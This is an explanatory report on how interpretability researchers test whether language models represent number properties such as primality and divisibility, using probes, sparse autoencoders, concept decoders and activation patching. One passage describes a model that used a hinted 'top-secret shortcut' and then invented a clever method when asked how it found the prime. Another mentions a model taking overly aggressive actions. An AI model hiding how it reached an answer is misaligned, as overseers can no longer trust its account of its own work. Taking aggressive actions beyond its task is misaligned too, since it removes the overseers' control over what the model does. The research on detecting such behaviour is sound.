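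Every model has a readable last digit. The remainder after division by 3 ranges from unreadable in GPT-2 to almost perfectly readable in Llama-3-8B, and size does not fully explain the difference, since Mamba-2.8B does much better than the larger Falcon-Mamba-7B. Only DeepSeek-V3 has a readable remainder for 7. (The negative scores are worse than guessing, probably because numbers with similar embeddings tend to be close in value, and two different numbers less than 7 apart never have the same remainder.)

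A probe can identify a number in Llama-3-8B almost exactly but cannot read its remainder after division by 7. A number's identity determines all its properties, as its written digits do, but a linear probe can read a property only if a boundary separates the activations for numbers that have it from the activations for those that don't. A model whose embeddings lack that arrangement would have to calculate the remainder in further steps.

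Fu and colleagues also tested numbers up to 999,999 in seven of the smaller models, using the last token's activations in a middle layer. The scores for 2, 5 and 10 were again nearly perfect, but the last digit is always in the last token, so an untrained network might also score well. The scores for 7, which depends on every digit, were between −1.8% and 2.7%. They report no score for 3 on these longer numbers, so their results don't show whether any of the models represents that 17079 is divisible by 3.

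Many earlier studies looked for waves in the embeddings using the Fourier transform, which measures how strongly a sequence repeats at each period. They didn't train a probe for the remainder. Fu and colleagues found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every model they examined that was trained on ordinary text, including simple word embeddings from before transformers. Even a list of how often each number occurs in the training text has these peaks. But a probe for the remainder does no better than guessing on that list or on an LSTM, an older type of network, even though the LSTM's peak at period 10 is larger than a transformer's.

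Their proof that this can happen uses embeddings with only one coordinate:

$$e(n)=A\,(n \bmod T)+B\left\lfloor \frac{n}{T}\right\rfloor$$

With $T=10$, $A=5$ and $B=0.03$, the numbers 17 and 27 have the values 35.03 and 35.06, while 18 has 40.03. All numbers up to 999 that end in 7 lie between 35 and 38, so a probe can easily separate them from the rest. If $B=31$ instead, 17 moves to 66 and 27 to 97, and numbers with other last digits fill the space between them. The best linear probe is then right at most 10.9% of the time, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. The Fourier peak at period 10 has exactly the same height in both cases, because it depends on the average value of the numbers that share a last digit, not on how spread out those values are.

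Fu and colleagues trained models of about 300 million parameters to find out when training produces remainders that a probe can read. With normal text, a transformer's score for the last digit was 85.4%. The score fell to 28.8% when they replaced the numbers with ones from other documents, which no longer fitted the surrounding words. It was 45.0% when the model could use only one number at a time, and 77.2% when it could use eight. When the researchers drew every number independently at random, keeping only the overall frequencies, the score fell to chance but the Fourier peaks remained. The models apparently learn remainders from the words around numbers and from how numbers occur together. Architecture also matters, since an LSTM's score rose from chance to 39% once each layer added its output to its input, as transformer layers do.

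Training on arithmetic produced a different pattern. Models that learned to add numbers of up to nine digits, split into three-digit tokens, had nearly perfect scores for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. Each output token is then a sum that starts again at 0 after 999, so keeping track of remainders helps. Models that added only single-token numbers stayed near chance. In base 15, the readable remainders were those for 3, 5 and 15. Similarly, Charton's models recognised multiples of 3 once he wrote the numbers in base 30. *Small Models, Smarter Learning* (Both, Hoover and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect in small models trained on products and sums modulo 45, whose embeddings grouped numbers by their remainders after division by 3 and 5. The embeddings showed no such groups when the modulus was 43, which is prime.

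### Has anyone probed for primality?

Nobody appears to have published a trained probe for primality in a pretrained language model. The closest work is *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers* (Africa, Kapoor and Sorg, 2025), which trained a small transformer to find the remainder when a large power is divided by another number, such as $750178^{996884}$ divided by 95. The paper plots the model's embeddings of the numbers from 1 to 100 in two or three dimensions, with primes and composites in different colours. There were no distinct clusters before a sudden improvement in the model's accuracy, and there was one larger cluster afterwards.

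This is weak evidence that the model did not represent primality. A two- or three-dimensional plot can easily miss a direction that a probe would find, and the same plots showed little separation between odd and even numbers. The task also did not require the model to recognise primes.

A researcher who trains the missing probe could easily get an impressive result for the wrong reason. Numbers that end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 are a sensible place to start, since their last digit reveals little about whether they are prime. There are 400 of them below 1,000, and 166 are prime. The other 234 are not, so always answering "not prime" scores 58.5%. Suppose the probe finds only a direction for divisibility by 3, and calls a number prime if it is not a multiple of 3. It gets 165 of the 166 primes right, missing only 3, and correctly rejects 133 composites. That makes 298 right answers out of 400, or 74.5%.

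A probe that beats the baseline by 16 points on numbers not used to train it may be detecting only divisibility by 3, not primality. A matched test like the one described earlier would reveal this, because it pairs each of the 100 composites that are not multiples of 3 with a prime of similar size and the same last digit. Shuffling the labels would not reveal it, because divisibility by 3 is related to primality. Comparing against an untrained network would not reveal it either if the trained model had learned to represent multiples of 3.

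| What the probe can read | Score on all 400 numbers | Score on 100 primes and 100 matched composites |
|---|---|---|
| Only the last digit | 58.5% | 50.0% |
| Divisibility by 3 | 74.5% | 50.0% |
| Divisibility by 3 and 7 | 83.5% | 68.5% |
| Primality | 100% | 100% |

On the matched set, the probe that detects only divisibility by 3 labels every number prime. A probe that also detects divisibility by 7 is more accurate, because 37 of the 100 composites are multiples of 7. It correctly labels the number 119 (7 × 17) composite, but it wrongly labels 121 (11 × 11) prime.

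The same problem could make a comparison between models misleading. Judging by Fu and colleagues' scores for remainders, a probe for primality on the 400 numbers might reach only the baseline with GPT-2, about 74.5% with Llama-3-8B and about 83.5% with DeepSeek-V3. Each increase would come only from the probe picking up one more divisor, but someone could take it as a sign that better models have a better concept of primality.

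If a model had memorised the 166 primes, a probe might find a direction for being on a list of primes, so testing with matched composites would not reveal the memorisation. Testing much longer numbers probably would.

### Information that the model may not use

A probe may detect information that the rest of the network doesn't use, as with the models that called tools indiscriminately. A model can also get an arithmetic question wrong even when a probe can decode the right answer from its activations. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, simple probes on three-digit additions could decode both the answer the model was about to give and the correct answer, whether or not the two agreed. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports a similar gap for comparisons between numbers in different notations, such as 580 and 5.7 × 10². Probes could often identify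 the larger number, while the models answered poorly.

Štefánik and colleagues tested whether probes could find the correct result in Llama 3.2 3B's activations when the model answered an arithmetic problem incorrectly. A probe on at least one layer found it for 26.3% of the multiplications the model got wrong. For division the figure was 94.4%, although the model answered only 5.9% of divisions correctly. These figures probably overstate how often the model had worked out the answer. The researchers counted a success on any layer, which gave the probes many chances to be right by luck. They also trained the probes on correct results, so a probe may have partly computed the result by combining information about the two inputs.

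There is also some evidence that models rely on what probes read. Kadlčík and colleagues checked whether arithmetic errors involved numbers that their probe misidentified. For Llama 3 1B, the probe misidentified only 0, 4, 977 and 999. The number 4 is the only one of these that could appear in their addition questions. It would be in about 0.4% of all pairs, but it was in 4.6% of the pairs that the model got wrong. Subtraction showed no such relation, since the misidentified numbers appear in about 0.6% of pairs and only 0.4% of the errors. With so few misidentified numbers, neither result is strong evidence. To find out whether the model uses a direction, a researcher has to change the activations along it and see whether the answer changes.

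Probes can still be useful without that test. The probes for addition errors led to detectors that predicted with more than 90% accuracy whether the model's answer was right. These detectors also worked well on word problems. A probe could similarly indicate that a "Yes" for 17063 is likely to be wrong, whether or not the model uses the information the probe detects.

Probes can also help choose between explanations. Suppose someone thinks a model rejects 17079 because it detects a multiple of 3. If a probe can read divisibility by 3 only in layers after "No" has taken a clear lead over "Yes", that is evidence against the explanation. If the probe can read it earlier, the explanation remains possible, and the researcher knows which layers and which direction to test next.

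A probe that fails in every layer also counts against an explanation, but less strongly, because the model may store the information in a form the probe cannot read. Fu and colleagues' probes scored low for 7 on longer numbers, which makes it less likely that those models detect that 17073 is 7 × 2439. But the probes read a middle layer at the last token of the number, and a model asked whether 17073 is prime could still compute the remainder in a later layer or at the question mark that follows.

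## Search the activations for features nobody named in advance

A researcher has to choose a property before training a probe to detect it. Fu and colleagues found that a number's remainder after division by 7 can be read from DeepSeek-V3's activations, and they found this because they looked for it. A model could also sort numbers by a property nobody has thought to test, such as how often a number appears near the word "prime" on web pages. To find features like that, researchers need a method that produces candidates from the activations alone. Individual neurons are the simplest candidates, but researchers who looked for a neuron that stood only for cats learned that there wasn't one, according to an overview by the blog Astral Codex Ten.

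### Why a single neuron rarely has one meaning

The usual explanation is superposition. A model can store more features than it has neurons if it gives each feature a direction and lets the directions overlap. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate this by storing three colours in two numbers. The same arrangement works for three divisors. Imagine a layer that has only two neurons and represents divisibility by 3, 5 and 7 with these directions, which are 120° apart:

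$$w_3=(1,\,0),\qquad w_5=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad w_7=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

If a number has more than one of these divisors, the layer adds up their directions.

| Number | Divisors among 3, 5 and 7 | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17077 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 17079 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 17075 | 5 | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| 17087 | 7 | −0.5 | −0.87 |
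| 17073 | 3 and 7 | 0.5 | −0.87 |
| 17115 | 3, 5 and 7 | 0 | 0 |

Each neuron responds to several divisors, but each direction represents only one. A later layer could recover the divisors by measuring how far the activations point along each direction and ignoring negative results. For 17079 the three measurements are 1, −½ and −½, so the layer would detect only divisibility by 3. For 17073 they are ½, −1 and ½, so it would correctly detect divisibility by 3 and 7, although at half strength.

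The method fails for 17115, which is divisible by 3, 5 and 7. The three directions cancel out and leave the same activations as for 17077, so a model that relied on these neurons would mistake 17115 for a prime. This would rarely happen, because only one number in 105 has all three divisors. Superposition works when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

It also works better in larger spaces. If $n$ directions of length 1 share a space of $d$ dimensions, the largest overlap $\mu$ between any two of them satisfies

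$$\mu\ \ge\ \sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d\,(n-1)}}$$

For three directions in two dimensions, the limit is 0.5. For 32,768 directions in 2,048 dimensions, it is 0.021, so each feature could interfere very little with any other. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that, for well-spaced directions, one can recover any combination of fewer than roughly $\sqrt{d}$ active features. If the active features are random, one can usually recover many more.

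It is uncertain how closely real models follow this picture. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in very small networks and described it as very unclear what would carry over to real ones. A network also needs more neurons per layer to compute certain families of yes-or-no properties than to only store the results, according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the theory. A model may therefore have room for a "divisible by 7" direction without having room for the calculation.

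### Rewriting the activations with a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder is a separate, much simpler network that tries to undo superposition. It rewrites the activations $h$ at one token as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary, which it learns in training. In the notation of Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, its encoder and decoder are

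$$z=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $z$ is the strength of one dictionary item. The encoder finds it much as a linear probe would, by measuring $h$ along a direction, and the function $\sigma$ sets negative results to zero. The decoder multiplies each item's strength by that item's own direction and adds everything up to get $\hat h$, an approximation of the original activations. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the loss

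$$\mathcal L=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\alpha\sum_i z_i$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many items or using them strongly. A larger $\alpha$ produces sparser descriptions and less accurate reconstructions. Some newer versions drop the second term and keep only a fixed number of the strongest items.

Nobody has to specify in advance which features the autoencoder should find. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) emphasised that the method needs only unlabelled activations and far less computation than training the model itself. It also described an ambitious hope that a complete list of a model's features could be used to guarantee the absence of dangerous behaviour such as deception.

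The items in a new dictionary have numbers but no names. To name one, researchers usually collect the passages where it is most active, show them to another language model along with the item's strength at each token, and ask for a short description. They can then test the description on new passages. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) gave a model each description and 200 passages, half of which activated the item, and had it predict which ones did. The average score was 0.72 (guessing would give about 0.5), and a quarter of the descriptions scored below 0.62.

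### An item labelled "whether a given number is a prime number"

One such item seems directly relevant to whether 17077 is prime. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing these dictionaries, lists it as item 15515 in a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and labels it "whether a given number is a prime number". GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, generated the label.

Neuronpedia's sample for this dictionary contains 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens. The item is active on about 3,800 of them, or 0.120%. Judging by its name, the dictionary has about 32,000 items, of which 40 are active on an average token, so the average item is also active on about 0.12% of tokens.

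The page also lists the output tokens that the item's direction would promote if it passed straight to the model's output. They include a semicolon, a full stop, "es", "ni" and "pro", and have no visible link to primes. This is only weak evidence against the label, because the item comes from the model's first layer and the 25 layers after it can change its effect.

The item's position in the first layer limits what it could plausibly detect. Gemma reads numbers one digit at a time, so for 17077 the model has had only one round of attention to combine the five digits. The model might recognise short primes it has memorised, but testing a five-digit number for divisors at that point would be difficult. The item could more easily respond to the words around a number. The sample comes from the Pile, a large text collection that includes automatically generated maths exercises, some of which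 ask whether a number is prime.

The label "Whether a given number is a prime number" could describe an item that distinguishes primes from composites, and so is active on 17077 but not on 17063. It could also describe an item that is active on both numbers because the passage is about primality.

To find out which it is, a researcher could reuse the 100 composites and 100 matched primes from the probe test, none of which is divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Each of these 200 numbers would appear once in a question about primality and once in an unrelated sentence, such as "The meeting is in room 137". The item counts as active on a number if its strength is above zero at the last digit, since the model hasn't read the whole number before then. The researcher then calculates

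$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{primes with the item active}}{\text{all numbers with the item active}},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\text{primes with the item active}}{\text{all primes tested}}$$

where each appearance of a number counts separately. The table gives the results that different items would produce, by this report's own arithmetic.

| What the item responds to | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
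| Primes in any sentence | 100% | 100% |
| Primes, but only in questions about primality | 100% | 50% |
| Any number in a question about primality | 50% | 50% |
| Any number with no factor of 2, 3 or 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Any number that ends in 7 | 50% | 21% |

Half of the numbers are prime, so an item that cannot distinguish primes from composites has a precision of 50%. Recall alone would be misleading, because an item that is active on every number has perfect recall.

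The test should also include text about primes that contains no numbers, such as a sentence about Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many of them. If the item is active there too, it probably responds to the topic. The researcher should also run the same test on every other item in the dictionary, because one with an unrelated label might separate primes from composites better.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, ranks the evidence for such labels. In its ranking, a label has weak support if it rests only on selected passages where the item is active, moderate support if it predicts activity on new passages, and stronger support if it survives difficult counterexamples and distinguishes the item from similar ones. Matched composites would be difficult counterexamples. Until someone runs a test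 like this, the label remains a reasonable hypothesis about the item.

### When an item is silent where it should be active

The model could represent primes even if recall is low, and the two-neuron example shows why. To describe 17073, an autoencoder could use its items for 3 and 7 at a strength of 1 each, for a penalty of 2. It could instead learn an item for multiples of 21, whose direction is the sum of the other two. That sum also has length 1, so the new item gives the same reconstruction for a penalty of 1. Training therefore favours a dictionary in which the "divisible by 3" item is inactive on multiples of 21.

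*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls this absorption and reports it in real dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B. The researchers asked the model for the first letter of words. One item seemed to stand for "starts with S", with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.81. But it was inactive on the word "short", although the model could spell the word and a probe could read its first letter. A separate item for "short" was active instead.

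The researchers then checked whether the "short" item had taken over the information about the first letter. Its direction pointed only about a fifth as far towards "starts with S" as the main item's did, but the "short" item was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching it off strongly affected the model's answer, but had no significant effect if they first removed the part of its direction that pointed towards "starts with S".

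Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested on language models, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss whenever one feature occurs only with a more general one, so more training won't necessarily remove it.

Another common problem is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary uses several items for what a smaller one represents with a single item. For example, one dictionary had separate items for words starting with "l" and with "L". Splitting is less harmful, because a researcher who finds both items can combine them.

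Both problems could affect an item for primes. The numbers 7 and 17 are common enough to have their own items, which could absorb the information that they are prime. A researcher who finds low recall should check which other items are active on the missed primes, and whether a probe can separate primes from matched composites using the same activations. If the probe succeeds where the item fails, the activations contain information about primes that the dictionary obscures.

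### Do dictionaries contain the model's own features?

If a dictionary listed the features a model really has, training another one on the same model should give about the same list. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. They counted an item as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a close match in the other dictionary. Only 30% of the 131,000 items were shared for Llama 3 8B, and 42% of about 33,000 for the much smaller Pythia 160M. Even with nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the items in each appeared in none of the others.

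Some of the unshared items had labels that scored above 0.85, so an item with a good label won't necessarily reappear. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses. So item 15515 could have an accurate label and still be absent from the next dictionary someone trains for Gemma.

Gerasimov and colleagues partly defend autoencoders. They trained 96 of them on activations from GPT-2 and found that an item from one reappeared, on average, in about 75% of the others. Most items reappeared either nearly always or almost never. The unstable items mattered little individually. Deleting them damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than deleting stable items did, even when the researchers deleted four times as many to allow for their lower activity. Unstable items also tended to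 respond to superficial patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable items.

As a group, the unstable items covered much the same region of the activations in every run. Two dictionaries can describe the same plane using different pairs of directions, just as one map can use north and east and another north-east and south-east. Such dictionaries describe the same information in different ways. This reply is convincing for GPT-2, but GPT-2 is a small model and its dictionaries had only 16,384 items. Paulo and Belrose found that agreement fell as dictionaries grew, so their result for Llama is harder to dismiss.

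A label can also be accurate without revealing anything the network learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) compared dictionaries for trained models with dictionaries for models with random weights, and the usual scores for labels did not distinguish the two. The likely reason is that each token has its own vector even before training, which is also why probes can succeed on untrained networks. A dictionary for an untrained network could contain an item that is active on the word "prime", and a label that mentioned this word would be accurate. This possibility is a particular concern for first-layer items like the one on Neuronpedia.

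*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the model, by freezing them at their random starting values. A few dictionary items from these partly random autoencoders predicted properties of a text almost as well as a few from fully trained ones.

Simpler methods can also do better than dictionaries. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a benchmark in which researchers changed the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to make it reply in a particular language. A direction computed from the average difference between its activations for different languages scored 84.5, while a similar method using dictionary items scored 42.3. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that the two methods used different layers, so the dictionary may not explain the whole gap. None of the first-letter items that Chanin and colleagues examined did as well as an ordinary probe.

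A benchmark with a known target isn't a completely fair test of a method for finding unknown features. A probe is the better choice for checking whether a model represents a feature someone has already named, such as divisibility by 3, and Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with one. They think an autoencoder is worth the effort when researchers want to make discoveries or use the same set of features for many questions. According to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic used an autoencoder to investigate why Claude Mythos Preview sometimes took overly aggressive actions, and found features that seemed to represent security risks and persistence after failure.

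As of 2026, few researchers still expect a sparse autoencoder to list all of a model's features, but many use one to find candidates. A sensible way to study primality would be to search its dictionary for items that separate primes from matched composites, look at the numbers the best ones misclassify, and then train probes for the properties those errors suggest.

### Describing activations in sentences

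A dictionary describes the activations for 17077 as a list of perhaps 40 items, and someone still has to work out what the combination means. Several newer tools use a language model to describe the activations in sentences, which are much easier to read but can be made up. Astral Codex Ten warns that these models tend to guess freely when they can't interpret the activations.

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, try to limit this by restricting the interpreter's input. An encoder reduces the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at each token to the 16 strongest of 32,768 learned concepts. A decoder, a modified copy of the same model, receives only those concepts and a question in English. The researchers trained the encoder and decoder together to predict the next 16 tokens of web text from the activations for the previous 16. They then trained the decoder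 to answer questions about what the original model was assuming about its users.

In one of their experiments, they asked the model for each prime from the 9,950th to the 9,999th and confirmed that it had not memorised the answers. They then asked again, this time giving it the answer in a hint as a "top-secret shortcut" and telling it to pretend it had worked the answer out. The model now answered correctly. When they asked whether it had used a shortcut, it tended to invent a clever method, such as "a special trick I've learned to quickly compute prime numbers".

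The decoder revealed the hint much more often. One of its responses was that the model was using a top-secret shortcut and pretending to have found the answer without help. But the most successful version skipped the 16 concepts and read the full activations. That removes the main safeguard, because nobody can trace its answers back to a short list of concepts.

These results need a control because Huang and colleagues asked about shortcuts only when the prompt contained a hint. A decoder that always reported a hint would have scored 100%. Asking the same question about prompts without a hint would show how often the decoder invents one. The hint was also written in the prompt, as in the earlier hint tests, so the experiment doesn't show that the decoder could report whether a model had noticed that 3 divides 17079.

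The researchers checked the decoder's more surprising claims by looking at which concepts were active, using labels that a separate process had written. They gave the model 50 harmful requests, such as how to build a bomb. The model usually cited the user's safety when it refused, but about half the time the decoder attributed the refusal to legal liability. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that mentioned legal or formal contexts.

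The concept may have been active because of the punctuation, since its label begins with "tokens like '.'" and the bomb request ends with a full stop. Testing harmless requests with the same punctuation would help rule this out. The other example has better support. Llama often ranks 9.11 above 9.9, and the decoder's output mentioned times and dates in about 30% of such comparisons. Date-related concepts were among the most active in over 90% of them. Earlier research had also found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrected the error, and that evidence does not depend on any label.

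A natural language autoencoder uses one model to turn activations into text and another to turn the text back into activations. If the text leaves out something important, the reconstruction should be worse, so comparing the reconstruction with the original activations is a way to check the text. Astral Codex Ten describes the method as a cross between a sparse autoencoder and a tool that puts activations into words.

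A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that every statement in the text is true. A description of the activations for 17077 might correctly mention a five-digit number and a question about primes, but falsely add that the model has checked for divisibility by 7. If the false statement hardly affects the reconstruction, training will do little to remove it. A researcher can test a statement by deleting or reversing it and measuring how much the reconstruction changes. If the reconstruction doesn't change, it provides no evidence for the statement.

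Readers of the *GoalScope* display have to judge such sentences for themselves. It shows a short Python function called is_prime, with a sentence for each token that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct read. Many of the sentences fit the code, such as "I'm checking if a number is prime" at the token "is". Others are gibberish or wrong. At the 3 in the line that starts the search for odd divisors, the sentence describes checking numbers "starting from 22", and according to one near the end, there is no code.

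Some of the sentences describe code that the model has not read yet. The function searches only up to the square root of the number, and the sentence at the token "max" mentions the square root several tokens before the expression that calculates it. The model's activations may already contain information about the code likely to follow. But whatever wrote the sentence may also have guessed, because most functions called is_prime stop at the square root. To test this, one could show the model many functions that search up to half the number, followed by a new one. If the sentence at "max" still mentioned the square root when the model itself predicted "half", the sentence would be a guess based on typical code rather than a description of the activations.

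In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues introduced a tool that avoids this type of guessing, because no second model writes the description. Astral Codex Ten calls it the Jacobian lens and explains how it works. For each word, such as "France", the researchers measure how small changes to the activations $h_\ell$ in a middle layer would affect the model's tendency to say that word later. They average this over about a thousand prompts, so that no single context dominates. With $s_w$ for the score of word $w$, the result is roughly the direction

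$$v_w=\mathbb E_{\text{prompts}}\!\left[\frac{\partial s_w}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

If the activations for a new prompt point strongly along $v_w$, the lens lists the word $w$. When the researchers asked Claude for the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, the lens listed "France", although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. To check that this was more than a plausible association, they replaced "France" with "China" in the activations, and Claude's answer changed to match. When they inserted concepts and asked Claude what it was thinking about, it named those concepts.

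These checks are stronger than judging whether a sentence sounds right. If the model were asked whether 17079 is prime, the lens might list "three" or "divisible" before the model answers "No". If neither word appeared, the model could still have used divisibility by 3. The lens detects only directions that push the model towards saying a particular word, and a model can calculate with information that it never puts into words.

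## Change a feature and see whether the answer changes

Even if a model's activations encode the fact that 3 divides 4323, the model may not use that fact when it answers "No". To test whether it does, researchers change the activations partway through a forward pass, let the remaining layers run as usual and compare the new answer with the old one. In one such experiment, researchers replaced "France" with "China" in Claude's activations.

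### Ablation, steering and patching

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output. The component might be a neuron, a whole layer or an attention head, which is one of several units that work side by side in an attention layer. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, compare three replacements: zeros, the component's average output, and its output on an unrelated text. To ablate an internal feature with a direction $\phi$ of length 1, a researcher can subtract the part of the activations $h$ that lies along $\phi$, which leaves $h-(\phi\cdot h)\phi$.

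Steering strengthens a feature or introduces one that was absent, usually by adding a multiple of its direction to $h$. If $\phi$ stands for "divisible by 3", adding it while the model processes the prime 4327 should make "No" more likely.

Štefánik and colleagues steered models on multiplications and divisions that the models had got wrong. For each number up to 999, the researchers constructed a vector that their probes decoded as that number, then mixed the vector for the correct result into the activations. With the best settings, this corrected up to 30% of the multiplication errors and 42% of the division errors. The later layers can therefore use numbers in the form that the probes decode. But the researchers supplied the right answers, so the experiment doesn't show that the models had computed them. Steering towards a wrong number would be a useful control, because the model should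 then give that number.

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, used it to test whether Llama 3 8B computes each digit of a sum separately. They picked out neurons whose activity depended on the units digits of the two numbers and copied their values from a run on 261 + 512 (773) into a run on 347 + 231 (578). The model answered 573, which has the units digit of the first sum and the other digits of the second.

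Across 200 pairs of additions, patching produced exactly the expected answer 51% of the time for the units digit, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The rates for the larger Llama 3 70B were only 24%, 15% and 33.5%. The units neurons in the 8B model clearly affect the units digit, but patching them often changes the answer in other ways too. It lowered the probability of the original answer by 79 percentage points on average, but raised that of the expected answer by only 31. About 11 points went to answers whose tens digit had also changed, and about 30 to answers that were not a mixture of the two sums.

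### A patching experiment on 4323 and 4327

The numbers 4323 (3 × 11 × 131) and 4327 (prime) differ only in their last digit. Suppose a model that reads one digit at a time, as Gemma does, correctly answers "No" for 4323 and "Yes" for 4327 without writing out any reasoning. The two runs are identical until the last digit, so any difference between the answers must start there.

The researcher runs the model on 4323 and saves the activations at the last digit in one of the middle layers. She then runs it on 4327, overwrites the activations at the same place with the saved ones and lets the model finish. She again measures the lead of "Yes" over "No", $d=s_{\text{Yes}}-s_{\text{No}}$.

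The share of the difference between the two runs that the patch restores is

$$R=\frac{d_{\text{patched}}-d_{4327}}{d_{4323}-d_{4327}}$$

This is 0 if the patch has no effect and 1 if the model answers exactly as it did for 4323. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

| Run | $d$ | Probability of "Yes", if only "Yes" and "No" are possible |
|---|---|---|
| 4327, unchanged | 2.0 | 88% |
| 4323, unchanged | −3.0 | 5% |
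| 4327, with activations from 4323 | −1.0 | 27% |

$$R=\frac{-1.0-2.0}{-3.0-2.0}=0.6$$

The patch restores 60% of the difference and changes the answer to "No". A patch that lowered $d$ only to 0.1 would restore 38%, but someone who looked only at the answer would see no effect.

The result depends on where the researcher patches. Copying the whole vector at the last digit before the first layer always gives $R=1$, because it is the same as typing a 3 instead of a 7. Copying the whole vector at the last position after the final layer also gives $R=1$, because the model computes its scores from that vector. Neither result helps explain how the model decides.

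So far the patch has copied every feature at that position. To test one feature, the researcher copies only the part along its direction:

$$h'=h_{4327}+\bigl[\phi\cdot(h_{4323}-h_{4327})\bigr]\phi$$

If $R$ stays close to 0.6, that single direction accounts for most of the effect.

Copying in the opposite direction, from 4327 into the run on 4323, can give a different result. This patch removes the feature for divisibility by 3, but 4323 is also a multiple of 11, so a model that detects both divisors would still answer "No". If $d$ rose from −3.0 to −2.5, the patch would restore only 10% of the difference, even though the model uses divisibility by 3. Removing the feature from 4317 would be a better test, because 4317 is 3 × 1439 and has no other small divisor.

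### Separating "divisible by 3" from "ends in 3"

A successful patch from 4323 into 4327 doesn't show that the direction stands for "divisible by 3". Unlike 4327, 4323 also ends in 3, is a multiple of 11 and is composite. A direction for any of these properties would have different values in the two runs, so patching it could also lower $d$. Copying from other numbers into the run on 4327 will help distinguish these possibilities.

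| Copy the direction from | If it stands for "divisible by 3" | If "ends in 3" | If "divisible by 11" | If "composite" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4323 = 3 × 11 × 131 | towards "No" | towards "No" | towards "No" | towards "No" |
| 4317 = 3 × 1439 | towards "No" | no change | no change | towards "No" |
| 4363, a prime | no change | towards "No" | no change | no change |
| 4367 = 11 × 397 | no change | no change | towards "No" | towards "No" |
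| 4307 = 59 × 73 | no change | no change | no change | towards "No" |
| 4337, a prime | no change | no change | no change | no change |

The numbers 4317 and 4363 distinguish between the two explanations. If 4317 moves the answer towards "No" and 4363 does not, the direction can't simply stand for "ends in 3". The remaining rows rule out 11 and compositeness in general as explanations. The last row is a control for damage. If even 4337 moves the answer towards "No", the edit is probably disrupting the calculation.

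For 4363 and 4337, the unpatched run may have nearly the same $d$ as the run on 4327. The denominator of $R$ is then close to zero, so the researcher should report the change in $d$ instead of $R$. Each row also needs many numbers of its type, since the model may have memorised any one of them.

### The 9.9 and 9.11 case

Transluce, an independent research lab, ran the experiment in which suppressing date-related neurons stopped Llama from ranking 9.11 above 9.9. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) published a description of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. A language model wrote the descriptions, which scored about as well as a human expert's on automated tests.

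In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, describes an experiment by Transluce. The researchers asked Llama whether 9.9 or 9.11 was bigger, and it wrongly said 9.11. They then looked up descriptions of the neurons that had been most active, especially on the word "bigger". Some of the descriptions mentioned the September 11 attacks, dates in general or Bible verses. 9.11 does come after 9.9 when both are dates or verses. When the researchers suppressed the neurons for dates and verses, Llama gave the right answer.

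This is evidence that the neurons contributed to the mistake, which their descriptions alone could not show. It's weaker evidence that Llama was treating the numbers as dates, because the same neurons might also respond to software versions, where 9.11 comes after 9.9. Comparing 9.9 with 9.45 would help test the date explanation, because no month has 45 days. If Llama made the same mistake with those numbers, and suppressing only the date neurons corrected it, dates would be a poor explanation.

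Yudkowsky's account covers one question, and a model that guessed at random would get it right half the time. Accuracy over many comparisons is a better measure. The comparisons should include pairs such as 9.3 and 9.45, where the number with more digits is bigger, because suppressing the neurons might just make the model prefer shorter numbers. Suppressing equally active neurons with unrelated descriptions would show whether the choice of neurons mattered.

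Yudkowsky praised the demonstration and said it was the first time he had seen anyone directly debug a language model's thought. He added that the same fix would have been trivial in a five-line Python program, and that knowing roughly what millions of neurons relate to is different from fully understanding one of them.

### When other components compensate

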